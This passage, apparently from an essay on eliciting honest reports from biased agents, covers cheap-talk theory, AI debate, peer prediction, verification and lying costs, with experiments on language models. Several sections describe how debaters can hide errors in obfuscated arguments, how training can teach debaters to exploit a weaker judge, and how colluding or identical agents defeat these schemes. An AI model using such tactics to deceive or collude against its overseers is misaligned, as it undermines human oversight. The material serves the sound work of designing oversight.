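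Battaglini's construction extends this to advisers who are biased about both items. Let the first adviser want 3 million extra for construction and 1 million extra for staff, and let the second want 1 million and 2 million extra. Each adviser still has one direction in which it has nothing to gain, the direction at right angles to its bias. The board asks the second adviser for three times the construction figure plus the staffing figure, and the first for the construction figure plus twice the staffing figure. Each question uses the other adviser's bias as its weights. With c for construction and s for staff, honest answers give

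3c + s = 35

c + 2s = 20

and the board solves for c = 10 and s = 5.

While the second adviser's answer stays at 35, the first can only trade 1 million of construction against 3 million of staff. The first adviser wants 13 for construction and 6 for staff. If it answers 25 instead of 20, the board sets 9 and 8, and the adviser's squared miss rises from 10 to 20. If it answers 15, the board sets 11 and 2, and the squared miss is again 20. The right budget is closer to what the first adviser wants than any other budget it can bring about. The same holds for the second adviser.

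The size of the biases does not matter, because the construction uses only their direction. An adviser who wanted 300 million and 100 million extra would give the same answer. Battaglini (2002), the published version, concludes that with several dimensions and more than one agent, full revelation is typically possible as long as the biases do not lie along the same line. Any two answers describe some pair of budgets, so the board never needs implausible beliefs to explain a contradiction, and the equilibrium survives occasional mistakes.

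The 1999 draft opens with the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act, in which environmental lobbies talked about health and the car industry talked about jobs. Under the construction, Congress should instead have asked the environmentalists about jobs and the car industry about health.

A single adviser cannot play this role if the two budgets are related. Larger warehouses need more builders and more staff, so a high staffing report also raises the board's estimate of construction costs. An adviser who wants more construction money would then exaggerate the staffing needs as well. *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin, 2007) shows that such spillovers limit communication. The second adviser's report removes the spillover by determining the board's estimate of the other quantity.

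### Limited budgets, noisy experts and secret deals

Battaglini's result holds even if the biases differ only slightly in direction, but a slight difference would be of little use in practice. If the biases were (3, 1) and (2.9, 1), the honest answers would be 35 and 34. If the first answer were mistakenly given as 35.1, the construction budget would rise from 10 to 11 million and the staffing budget would fall from 5 to 2.1 million.

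A more basic objection is that two agents may give answers that can't both be true. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) considers a policymaker who divides a fixed budget among education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. The policymaker asks each about the other's favorite. Suppose the budget is 100 and the right amounts are 50 for education and 40 for the military. If the left-wing analyst truthfully says 40 for the military but the right-wing analyst says 70 for education, the answers add up to 110. The policymaker must respond in a way that gives neither analyst a reason to cause such a clash.

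Here a solution exists, because giving everything to healthcare would hurt whichever analyst lied. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when biases are very large, full revelation depends on whether the principal can choose an outcome that, like this one, is as far as possible from what both agents want. If the possible states fill a disc, for example, such an outcome exists only if both biases point in exactly the same direction. With smaller biases, full revelation is possible whenever the lengths of the two biases add up to at most half the greatest distance between two states.

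Such punishments can be far out of proportion to the disagreement that triggers them. If small disagreements are allowed only small consequences, full revelation on a disc fails for any two biases, however small, that differ in direction. Under mild conditions, the agents can still convey some information even with enormous biases, as long as the biases are not exactly opposed. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) has a more encouraging result for a principal that is unsure of both the direction and the size of the biases. In its model, whenever full revelation is possible, it is also possible with small punishments for small deviations.

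Experts are also rarely certain of the facts. *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts* finds that full revelation is then impossible, because the more experts' signals the principal combines to reduce noise, the less truthful each expert's report becomes. The loss shrinks toward zero, however, as the experts' information improves or their number grows. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, likewise get arbitrarily close to full revelation when the noise is small and the range of states is large enough. I expect less revelation in practice, and Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, found that partial revelation was the norm in the laboratory.

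Battaglini argues that his construction resists collusion. In the example above, both advisers would prefer budgets of 11 and 6 million to the right ones, and they could get those budgets if the first answered 23 instead of 20 and the second answered 39 instead of 35. But if the second answers 39, the first does better with 22 than with 23. The second's best reply to 22 is 37, the first's best reply to 37 is 21, and further best replies lead back to the true answers.

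This protects the board only if the advisers cannot enforce a deal with each other. In *Eliciting information from a committee*, Zapechelnyuk (2013) studies experts who can coordinate their reports. Under fairly general conditions, a principal can get full disclosure from them only if no other outcome would suit all of them better. The two advisers both prefer 11 and 6, so if they can coordinate, the board cannot learn everything they know, even by committing to a rule in advance.

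### When the agents' goals surround the principal's

Agents whose biases offset each other cannot all gain from a joint lie. Suppose one adviser wants 3 million more than the board does and another wants 1 million less. If the first gets a weight of 1/4 and the second 3/4, their biases average to zero. With squared losses, the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs then equals the board's payoff minus a constant, so any change that hurts the board must hurt at least one adviser.

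Collina and colleagues build their model of competing AI providers on this condition. It requires weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and state y. Here Uᵢ is agent i's payoff, u is the user's, and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In geometric terms, the user's payoff function lies within ε of the convex hull of the agents' functions, the set of all their weighted averages. A doctor might consult several AI systems, each of which wants good treatment but also favors one company's drugs. If every drug belongs to one of these companies, the favoritism cancels out in the average.

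The agents commit to conversation rules in advance, as in Bayesian persuasion. Collina and colleagues prove that if a perfectly aligned agent could lead the user to the best action, the user does as well in every equilibrium as with that agent, to within 2ε. Any agent could switch to the perfectly helpful rule, and the result would be the same whichever agent switched. In equilibrium, no agent gains by switching. The weighted average of their payoffs is therefore at least as high in equilibrium as after a switch, and that average tracks the user's payoff to within ε.

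A second theorem covers a user who can learn each action's value only approximately, states beliefs honestly, and picks better actions more often but not always the best one. Its guarantee includes additional losses, which can be large. It relies on a general result about how fast two honest speakers come to agree. With two possible actions, ensuring that the user's estimates are within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability would take about 120 trillion rounds of conversation. Real conversations may do far better than this worst case, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

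The third theorem requires less of the user, who evaluates all the agents, picks the best one and talks only to that one. In every equilibrium, the user again gets at least what a perfectly aligned agent would provide, minus 2ε, with no assumption about how much such an agent could teach. The first proof applies almost unchanged, because an agent the user passed over can always win the user back by offering the perfectly helpful rule.

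The condition is weaker than having one aligned agent, but it still excludes some natural cases. A prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a defense lawyer who always wants an acquittal do not satisfy it, because no average of their payoffs depends on guilt. Competition may still help the judge there, because as long as the evidence leaves her unsure, one of the two would gain from further investigation. Equilibria are also hard to compute. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof that even computing one agent's best reply is NP-hard when several agents compete.

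Collina and colleagues tested whether averaging imperfect models gives a closer match to a user. In the first test, GPT-4.1 mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset under a prompt that described an ordinary person with common sense, and these scores represented the user's values. The same model then scored the scenarios under 100 rephrasings of the prompt, and each rephrasing served as a misaligned agent. The second test used average human ratings from MovieLens, a film dataset, and 100 versions of a prompt about film taste.

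| Test | Cut in squared error, best weights adding up to 1 | Cut with any nonnegative weights | Agents that received weight in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | about 52% | about 52% | about 18 |
| MovieLens | about 71% | about 75% | about 26 |

The cuts are measured against the best single agent, using scenarios or films that Collina and colleagues had not used to choose the weights. A plain average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single agent. Prompts with more distinct outlooks, such as those of a utilitarian or a legal analyst, gave similar results. A third test used real survey answers from OpinionQA, a polling dataset, and the opinions of nine language models. The best nonnegative combination again matched individual respondents better than the best single model did.

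These tests support the idea more than they support the theorems. The theorems use the largest error over all actions and states, while the tests measure the average squared error. Also, in the ETHICS test, one model played both the user and all the agents, which makes a good match easier.

Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria of the game in which the user picks one agent. The games they tested had three to five states, three to nine actions and up to six agents. The user's payoff never fell below the predicted bound and usually exceeded it. Adding a second agent often raised the payoff significantly.

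### Debate before a weaker judge

AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, deliberately gives two AI systems opposing interests. The systems argue for different answers, a human or a weaker model judges them, and each system is rewarded only for winning. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Two opposed systems can help a judge who has time to look at only one of 1,024 invoices. The first system reports the total and a subtotal for each half, and the judge checks that the subtotals add up to the total. If the opponent thinks the total is wrong, it picks the half with the wrong subtotal, and the first system has to split that half again. After ten rounds, the judge has checked ten small sums and looks at the one invoice left. A false total forces at least one false subtotal at every split, so an opponent that can add correctly will always expose it.

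This depends on the opponent's ability to find the error. In an obfuscated argument, one debater breaks a problem into many steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side can feasibly work out which. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false without being able to identify the wrong step. Similarly, a computer can quickly establish that a large number is not prime, but no known method quickly finds its factors. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one hidden error, an opponent that picks a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the error.

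In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be right, rather than having to find the bad step. If it cannot tell a thousand steps apart, it gives each a probability of 99.9%. The first debater must then show that some of these estimates are off, which it cannot do if it doesn't know where the error is either. The estimates imply one expected error across the thousand steps, so the conclusion does not stand. The guarantee requires arguments whose conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. A sound proof in which each of a thousand steps must hold might not qualify.

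Experiments with actual judges give mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas hearing a single advocate left it at about 50%. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

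Even with the improvement, the judges end up knowing little. If the two answers are equally likely and both kinds of error are equally common, a verdict that is right 57.6% of the time carries about 0.02 bits, and one that is right 65.3% of the time carries about 0.07 bits. Judges who were very confident after the debate were more reliable, so a principal who also asks how confident the judges are can learn more.

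AI judges started with higher scores and improved less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model heard both and judged whether the solution was right. The study compared this judge with one that heard only the proposer, using a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

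| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single independent critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

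Training debaters can teach them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which training against a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. They cite another in which debate training reduced reward hacking, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

### Paying agents for matching reports

When nobody can check even one step, the principal can use peer prediction, which means paying agents according to how their reports relate to each other. In a version by the computer scientists Kong and Schoenebeck, the payment is the mutual information between the reports.

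Suppose two inspectors examine the same large batch of machine parts, half of which are faulty. Each judges 90% of the parts correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If both report honestly, they agree on 82% of the parts, and their reports share 0.32 bits of information per part. If one inspector reverses a random fifth of their reports, the shared information drops to 0.11 bits per part. If that inspector instead calls every part faulty, the shared information drops to zero.

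Honesty is an equilibrium because of the data-processing inequality from the opening section. An inspector learns about the other's reports only by examining the parts itself. No change it makes to its findings before reporting them can increase the information they contain about the other's reports, so it cannot earn more by lying than by telling the truth.

The principal pays for shared information, however, and inspectors can share information without reporting truthfully. If one inspector always swaps "faulty" and "sound", the payment stays the same. If both agree to call every part with an odd serial number faulty, they share a full bit per part, about three times what honest inspectors earn. The payment also has to outweigh the agent's other interests. An inspector who earns a dollar for each part it calls faulty gains 50 cents per part by calling them all faulty, so the principal must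 pay more than about $1.56 per bit to deter this.

### Copies of one model

Each of these schemes fails for a different reason when the agents are identical. If two copies of a model have the same bias, Battaglini's two questions become one, and the principal can no longer solve for the state. The convex hull of identical payoffs is a single point, so adding copies doesn't bring the hull any closer to the user's payoff. If two inspectors make exactly the same mistakes, their reports share a full bit of information per part, so they are paid as much as two perfect inspectors.

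The rules of debate give even identical copies of a model opposed interests, but not different knowledge. If both copies believe the same falsehood, neither is likely to expose it. In debates over subjective questions, models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, 2025). If this also holds for factual questions, debate between copies favors the model's existing beliefs, which helps the judge only when those beliefs are correct.

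Juries have a similar weakness. In the panels of similar AI judges that Carro and colleagues studied, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

The diversity needed depends on how much the agents' errors overlap. Collina and colleagues show that if agents' payoffs are independent draws that equal the user's on average, 415 agents are enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability when there are 10 actions and 10 states. Adding agents would not remove an error that all of them share. If half the variance in each agent's error is common to all, averaging 100 agents removes 49.5% of the total variance, and averaging a million removes no more than half.

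Different prompts can make copies disagree, as they did in the ETHICS test, but they may not remove the mistakes that come from shared training. The principal cannot detect such mistakes from the agents' reports alone, because agents that share a mistake agree just as they would if they were right. It also needs at least some questions whose answers it can check.

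## Checking reports and paying for accuracy

Suppose the warehouse adviser holds a surveyor's certificate stating the right budget, which the adviser can show to the board or hide but cannot forge. Wolitzky points out that such evidence differs from cheap talk because the messages available to the agent depend on the state. An adviser whose surveyor found 4 million can still say the right budget is 16 million, but only an adviser whose surveyor found 16 million can prove it.

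### Evidence that the agent can withhold

If the board learned nothing from silence, it would set 10 million, as before. An adviser with a certificate for 12 or 16 million would rather show it. Silence would then mean that the figure is 4 or 8 million, so the board would respond with 6 million, and an adviser with a certificate for 8 million would show it too. Silence would then mean 4 million, so the board learns the exact figure whether or not the adviser speaks. Economists call this unravelling, and it happens whether the adviser wants 3 million extra or 300 million.

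Vague statements unravel in the same way. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterward and enforce a guarantee. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven.

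*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a short proof that if a salesman can conceal facts but not misstate them, in equilibrium the buyer values the product at what the facts justify. The salesman can always secure that valuation by showing everything, so the buyer never undervalues the product. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, and since they are never too low, they are never too high either. If the buyer has time for only three of ten test results, in one equilibrium the salesman shows the best three and the buyer infers that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three.

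Milgrom notes that the buyer must also be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". Otherwise, an agent with bad news can pass for one with no news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) finds that managers then disclose only part of what they know. Suppose a firm is worth anything from 0 to 20 million dollars, with every value equally likely, and its managers want investors to value it as highly as possible. There is a 75% chance that the managers know the value and can prove it. They disclose it only if it is above 6.67 million. Half of silent firms have managers who don't know the value, and half have managers who are hiding bad news. These two groups are worth an average of 10 million and 3.33 million respectively. Investors therefore value a silent firm at 6.67 million, so managers who know their firm is worth less gain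 by hiding it.

The investors' expected squared error is 78% higher than if managers always showed the evidence they had. Even if 99% of managers had evidence, those who did would hide any value below 1.8 million.

Sometimes the quality of a product is too hard to verify, but a buyer can easily see whether it breaks down. Grossman shows that a full warranty can then replace evidence. Any seller could offer a risk-averse buyer full cover at the highest price the buyer would pay for it, and no other contract would make one of them better off without hurting the other. A seller who prefers to offer less cover must therefore expect to gain at the buyer's expense, so the buyer refuses. With full cover, the buyer still doesn't know the quality of the product but no longer needs to. (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman survey the wider theory in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (2025).)

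### Checking one part of a case

A principal may be able to check some of the facts itself. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, consider an employer who has time to call only one of an applicant's two previous employers. The applicant always wants the job. Performance in each earlier job is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the employer wants to hire only if the two numbers add up to at least 1.

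If the employer picks which job to check and hires when the number is at least 1/2, a quarter of the decisions are wrong. Letting the applicant choose the job and hiring when the number is at least 2/3 reduces this to a sixth. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better.

Some mistakes are unavoidable because undeserving applicants can copy deserving ones. Suppose performance in each job is either good or bad, and only applicants who were good in both jobs deserve to be hired. An applicant who was good in only one job can say whatever a deserving applicant would say, and passes if the employer checks that job. The chances of a mistake with a deserving applicant, one who was good only in the first job, and one who was good only in the second therefore add up to at least 1 under any rule.

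With two aspects and one check, however, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. If a share δ of applicants deserve the job, rejecting everyone is wrong with probability δ. Asking applicants for both numbers and checking one at random is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these probabilities cannot exceed 1/3.

The best rule is also an equilibrium when the principal cannot commit to it, but Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) note in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* that this case also has many other equilibria that are worse for the principal.

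A single check can sometimes reveal everything the agent knows. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) gives an example in which a candidate has a math skill x and a coding skill y, and a firm can test only one of them. The candidate wants the firm's estimate of x + y to be as high as possible. The firm asks for the ratio p = x/(x + y), then tests math with probability p and coding otherwise. A candidate with a math skill of 0.6 and a coding skill of 0.2 reports 0.75. If the firm tests math and sees 0.6, it can use the ratio to work out that the coding skill is 0.2.

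If the candidate reports 0.5 instead, the firm infers a total of 1.2 when it gives a math test and 0.4 when it gives a coding test. The average is 0.8, the true total, so the lie doesn't raise the firm's estimate on average. But it makes the estimate vary with the test, so whether the candidate benefits depends on how their reward rises with the estimate.

| Candidate's reward | If honest | If reporting 0.5, on average |
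|---|---|---|
| The estimated total | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Its square root | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Its square | 0.64 | 0.80 |

If the reward is the square, no other testing rule works either. A candidate with the same math skill but no coding skill would be tempted to pose as this one, and only a coding test would expose the lie. To deter that lie, a rule must test coding at least 44% of the time. To deter the candidate with only the coding skill, it must test math at least 94% of the time. These add up to more than 100%, so no rule can do both.

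Let V(x, y) be the candidate's reward when the firm believes the skills are x and y, with V(0, 0) = 0. Carroll and Egorov prove that the firm can learn both skills exactly when

V(x, y) ≤ V(x, 0) + V(0, y)

for every x and y. With more than two skills, full learning is possible if each skill adds less to the reward when the others are high, and impossible if it always adds more. Glazer and Rubinstein's employer fails the test. An applicant with two scores of 0.6 deserves the job, but either score alone is worth nothing, so some mistakes remain.

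These two papers let the principal design the checking rule, whereas *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) studies a buyer who cannot commit to one and a seller who always wants a sale. The seller's words can affect the purchase only if the buyer can check something, because they can then influence what the buyer checks. Suppose a phone costs $80 and has two features, each equally likely to be good or bad and worth $100 to the buyer if good. A buyer who checks one at random and buys if it is good buys half the time and gains $35 on average. If the seller points to the better feature and the buyer checks that one instead, the buyer buys 75% of the time and gains $40 on average.

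Cheaper checking can also make reports less informative. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), an agent commits to a policy for public messages, and each member of the audience can pay to verify the facts. When verification becomes cheaper, the audience is more likely to check messages that would change its beliefs a lot, so the agent chooses a vaguer policy. People who don't check then learn less.

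### Lies that cost something

Most lies are neither free nor impossible. An agent may face a random audit, spend time falsifying accounts or simply dislike lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such a cost to the standard model. If the right budget is θ, the adviser reports r and the board sets a, the adviser's payoff becomes

−(a − θ − b)² − k(r − θ)²

where k is the weight on lying. Suppose again that the right budget can be anywhere from 0 to 20 million dollars and the adviser wants 3 million extra. Let k equal 1, so that the adviser minds a false report as much as an equally large miss in the budget.

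In the equilibrium that Kartik studies, the adviser exaggerates most figures by about 3 million and the board subtracts the excess. Unlike under cheap talk, this fixed amount is stable. Another 0.1 million would reduce the adviser's squared miss on the budget from 9 to 8.41, a gain of 0.59, but would raise the cost of lying from 9 to 9.61. The adviser therefore stops at about 3 million. Exaggeration is smaller near the bottom of the range, and the board recovers the right figure from

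θ = r − 3(1 − e^(−r/3))

For example, the board correctly reads a report of 10.92 million as 8 million, but the adviser still bears the penalty for lying. An adviser who told the truth would do worse, because the board would subtract almost 3 million from an honest figure too.

This decoding fails near the top of the scale. An adviser whose right figure is 19 million would have to report about 22 million, but the form allows at most 20 million. Advisers with any right figure above 15.9 million therefore all report 20 million, and the board responds with 17.9 million, the average right figure in that group. An adviser whose right figure is exactly 15.9 million is indifferent between joining the group and reporting 18.9 million. Kartik proves that some pooling of this kind remains no matter how high the cost of lying is, as long as telling the truth costs least and the scale has a top. If neither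 the state nor claims about it have an upper bound, full revelation is possible at any positive cost of lying.

| Weight k on lying | Report when the right figure is 8 | Figures the board learns exactly | Board's average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheap talk) | no fixed number | none | 17.3 |
| 0.25 | 17.12 | below 9.6 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 10.92 | below 15.9 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 8.75 | below 18.8 | 0.007 |

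Even a modest cost of lying therefore helps more than a large reduction in bias. It also allows communication at larger biases. When k is 1, the report carries some information at any bias below 25 million, compared with 5 million under cheap talk.

### Paying for accuracy

One way to make lying costly is to pay for accuracy. Suppose the board asks the adviser how likely the site is to flood within a year, and the adviser reports a probability r. A year later, the board pays

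S × (1 − (o − r)²)

where o is 1 if the site flooded and 0 if it did not. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected payment is highest when the adviser reports their true belief. If S is $1,000 and the adviser believes the chance is 30%, reporting 30% earns $790 on average, reporting 50% earns $750 and reporting zero earns $700. The square is essential. If the payment were S × (1 − |o − r|), reporting zero would still earn $700, but the honest answer would earn only $580.

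Misreporting by an amount d costs the adviser S × d² on average, so small lies are almost free. This is a problem if the adviser also cares about the decision. Suppose the board will build a flood wall if r is at least 50%, and the adviser privately gains $1,000 from the wall. An adviser who believes the chance is 45% loses S × 0.05² on average by reporting 50%. S must be at least $400,000 to deter this lie, and at least $10 million to deter an adviser who believes the chance is 49%.

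A board that knows how much the adviser gains can get honest reports much more cheaply. It charges the adviser $1,000 whenever it builds the wall, which cancels the private gain, and then even a tiny scoring payment makes honesty the adviser's best choice. If the board underestimates the gain by $100, however, deterring the 45% adviser takes an S of $40,000.

For the warehouse budget, a charge can make the adviser report truthfully without any later check. Suppose each unit of squared miss costs the adviser $1,000, and the board charges the adviser $6,000 for every million in the budget. If the adviser's bias is 3 million and the right figure is 10 million, a budget of 10 million costs the adviser $9,000 in squared miss and $60,000 in charges, or $69,000. A budget of 9 or 11 million costs $70,000. The adviser therefore reports the truth, and the board can return the average charge as a fixed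 fee. But if the bias is 5 million, the charge still leaves a bias of 2 million, and the adviser can again credibly reveal only a range.

A scoring rule can also let the principal learn about many facts by checking only one. Suppose an agent knows what share of a million invoices are false. The principal asks for the share, inspects one invoice at random and pays according to the same formula, with o equal to 1 if that invoice is false. The agent earns the most on average by reporting the true share, but overstating it by one percentage point costs the agent only $1 on average when S is $10,000. Carroll and Egorov cite a related result by Azar and Micali, in which a principal who can design the payments gets an approximately correct value from a long list of facts by checking one of them.

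### The extra bits that honesty requires

Payments can also require more communication. Suppose two managers want the same truck, and the company wants to give it to the one who values it more. Each value is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, all equally likely, so stating one takes 10 bits. Honest managers can write their values in binary and announce one digit at a time, starting from the left, until their digits differ. This takes about 4 bits on average.

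Selfish managers would exaggerate their values. The company can prevent this by charging the winner the loser's value, as in a second-price auction, but it then has to know that value. The loser must therefore announce the remaining digits of its value, about eight, which raises the average communication from 4 bits to 12.

Fadel and Segal named this increase in their 2009 paper *The Communication Cost of Selfishness*. A protocol has to work out payments, and it may also have to hide what one agent has said from another, who could otherwise use it to choose a better lie. Fadel and Segal proved that the increase is at most exponential. A 10-bit conversation has at most 1,023 points at which someone might have to speak. The agents could instead state in advance what they would say at each one, which provides enough information to calculate the payments.

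Fadel and Segal showed that the increase in communication can be exponential when honesty only has to be best on average, given what each agent believes about the others. They left open whether this holds when honesty has to be best whatever the others know. In 2021, Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues proved that it does, even with two agents. Selfish agents may therefore need a channel with far more capacity than honest agents would. The problem doesn't arise with one agent and no outside information, because the principal can announce a price for each decision in advance.

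### When the principal cannot check

The main objection to all these devices is that they need either something to check the agent's report against or a penalty the agent minds, and both may be missing when the agent knows far more than the principal. In Grossman's example, a doctor would have to give a patient years of medical training to explain their work on ulcers. The doctor could instead claim to be the best in the world, but nobody could easily verify that.

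Suppose a lie is worth $1,000 to an agent and the principal audits one report in ten. If an audit always exposes the lie, a penalty of just over $10,000 deters it. If an audit exposes the lie only one time in a hundred, the penalty must exceed $1 million. An agent who knows which lies are hard to recognize will choose those, so a good record on easy questions is weak evidence of honesty on hard ones.

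The objection is weaker when the principal can observe a consequence without understanding its cause. A buyer who knows nothing about engines can tell when a car breaks down, and a board that can't assess flood risk can see whether the site flooded. But a penalty deters the agent only if the consequence appears while the agent still has something to lose, so an adviser who expects to retire in five years will not be deterred by a penalty for a design flaw that appears after twenty.

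The budget charge worked without any check on the report because the adviser wanted a higher budget when the right figure was higher. Suppose instead that the adviser always wants the largest possible budget and nobody will ever learn the right figure. Each combination of budget and payment is then worth the same to the adviser whatever the right figure is. Payments can at most make the adviser indifferent between reports, which removes the reason to lie but gives no reason to tell the truth.

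## What people and language models do in these games

The limits above assume that the agent works out which report serves it best and that the principal interprets the report correctly. Real ones may do neither, so how many bits the principal receives is partly an empirical question. In experiments, people reveal more than the theory allows. Language models revealed far more than people in a large 2026 test, but they had little reason to withhold information in it.

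### People in the laboratory

Cai and Wang (2003; journal version 2006), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had students in Los Angeles play a small version of the game for money. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, all equally likely. The agent saw the state and sent the principal one of these numbers, or had the computer pick one at random from a set the agent chose. The principal then chose an action from 1 to 9. The principal earned 110 points minus a penalty that grew with the distance between the action and the state. The agent's penalty grew with the distance between the action and the state plus d, so d is the bias. The computer never paired the same two people twice, and showed both players the true state after each round.

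| Bias d | Correlation of state and report: predicted, actual | Correlation of state and action: predicted, actual | Principal's average points: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.88 | 110.0, 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.83 | 95.4, 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.62 | 87.4, 83.7 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.21 | 71.6, 65.8 |

The predictions come from the most informative equilibrium. As predicted, reports carried less information as the bias grew. But at every bias where the theory rules out full honesty, reports followed the state more closely than any equilibrium allows. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, treat this overcommunication as one of the established findings from 25 years of such experiments. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found it again with Taiwanese subjects.

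The excess is small when measured in bits. At d = 4, where the only equilibrium is babbling, Cai and Wang's counts imply that a report carried about 0.18 of the 2.32 bits in the state. Agents sent a 9 in 332 of 580 rounds, and the state in those rounds averaged about 6.

The extra information did not help the principals at that bias. They earned an average of 65.8 points, but would have averaged 71.6 by ignoring every report and always choosing 5. A principal who knew how often each report came from each state would have chosen 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6 after hearing 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, respectively, and would have earned about 77 points. The real principals trusted high reports too much. After hearing a 9, half of them chose 7 or more. In two further sessions with milder penalties for large misses, principals at d = 4 did about as well as they would have by ignoring the reports.

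One explanation for overcommunication is that people dislike lying. This dislike acts like the lying costs in Kartik's model, where the agent exaggerates but the principal can correct for it. Another explanation is that people think only a step or two ahead. The simplest agent tells the truth, and the simplest principal believes it. A shrewder agent expects to be believed, so it names the action it wants, and a shrewder principal subtracts the bias. Cai and Wang could sort about three quarters of their subjects into types like these, and the mix of types, with some random error added, reproduced the results well. A third explanation also fit the results well. It assumes that people judge each other correctly but make mistakes, and that they make a mistake less often when it would lose them more.

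The individual reports suggest that limited reasoning is at least part of the answer. At d = 4, an agent who saw a 1 wanted the principal to choose 5, and 5 was the most common report in that state. The next most common was 9, the right report for an agent who expects the principal to subtract 4. When the state was below 9, only 77 of 468 reports were true. A dislike of lying also doesn't explain why the principals lost points, because principals who knew how much agents disliked lying would have read the reports correctly and done at least as well as by ignoring them.

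Cai and Wang also tested whether principals simply defer to experts. They made the agents less expert by giving them a signal that was a random number 10% of the time, and the results hardly changed.

Practice made no clear difference over 31 rounds at d = 4. But *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) found that agents exaggerated more and more as the game went on, in a laboratory game with two competing agents whose biases the principal did not know. Overcommunication may therefore depend on how much people can learn about each other, and 31 rounds with strangers is not much experience.

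### Algorithms that learn inside the game

A reinforcement learner tries out actions and gradually favors those that have brought the highest rewards. It has no aversion to lying and does not model what the other player is thinking. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two such learners play the standard game, one as agent and one as principal, with six states spaced evenly from 0 to 1. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias, and play usually settled within a million rounds.

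The learners nearly always reached an equilibrium or came very close to one. When the bias was between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached the most or second most informative equilibrium. Full honesty is an equilibrium when the bias is below 0.1, because of the gaps between states, but the learners told the whole truth only when the bias was close to zero. So they revealed a little less than the theory allows, whereas people reveal more. Slower, longer exploration brought the learners closer to the best equilibrium. In one variant, in which low states were more likely than high ones, the principal ended up worse off than if it had ignored the agent. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this.

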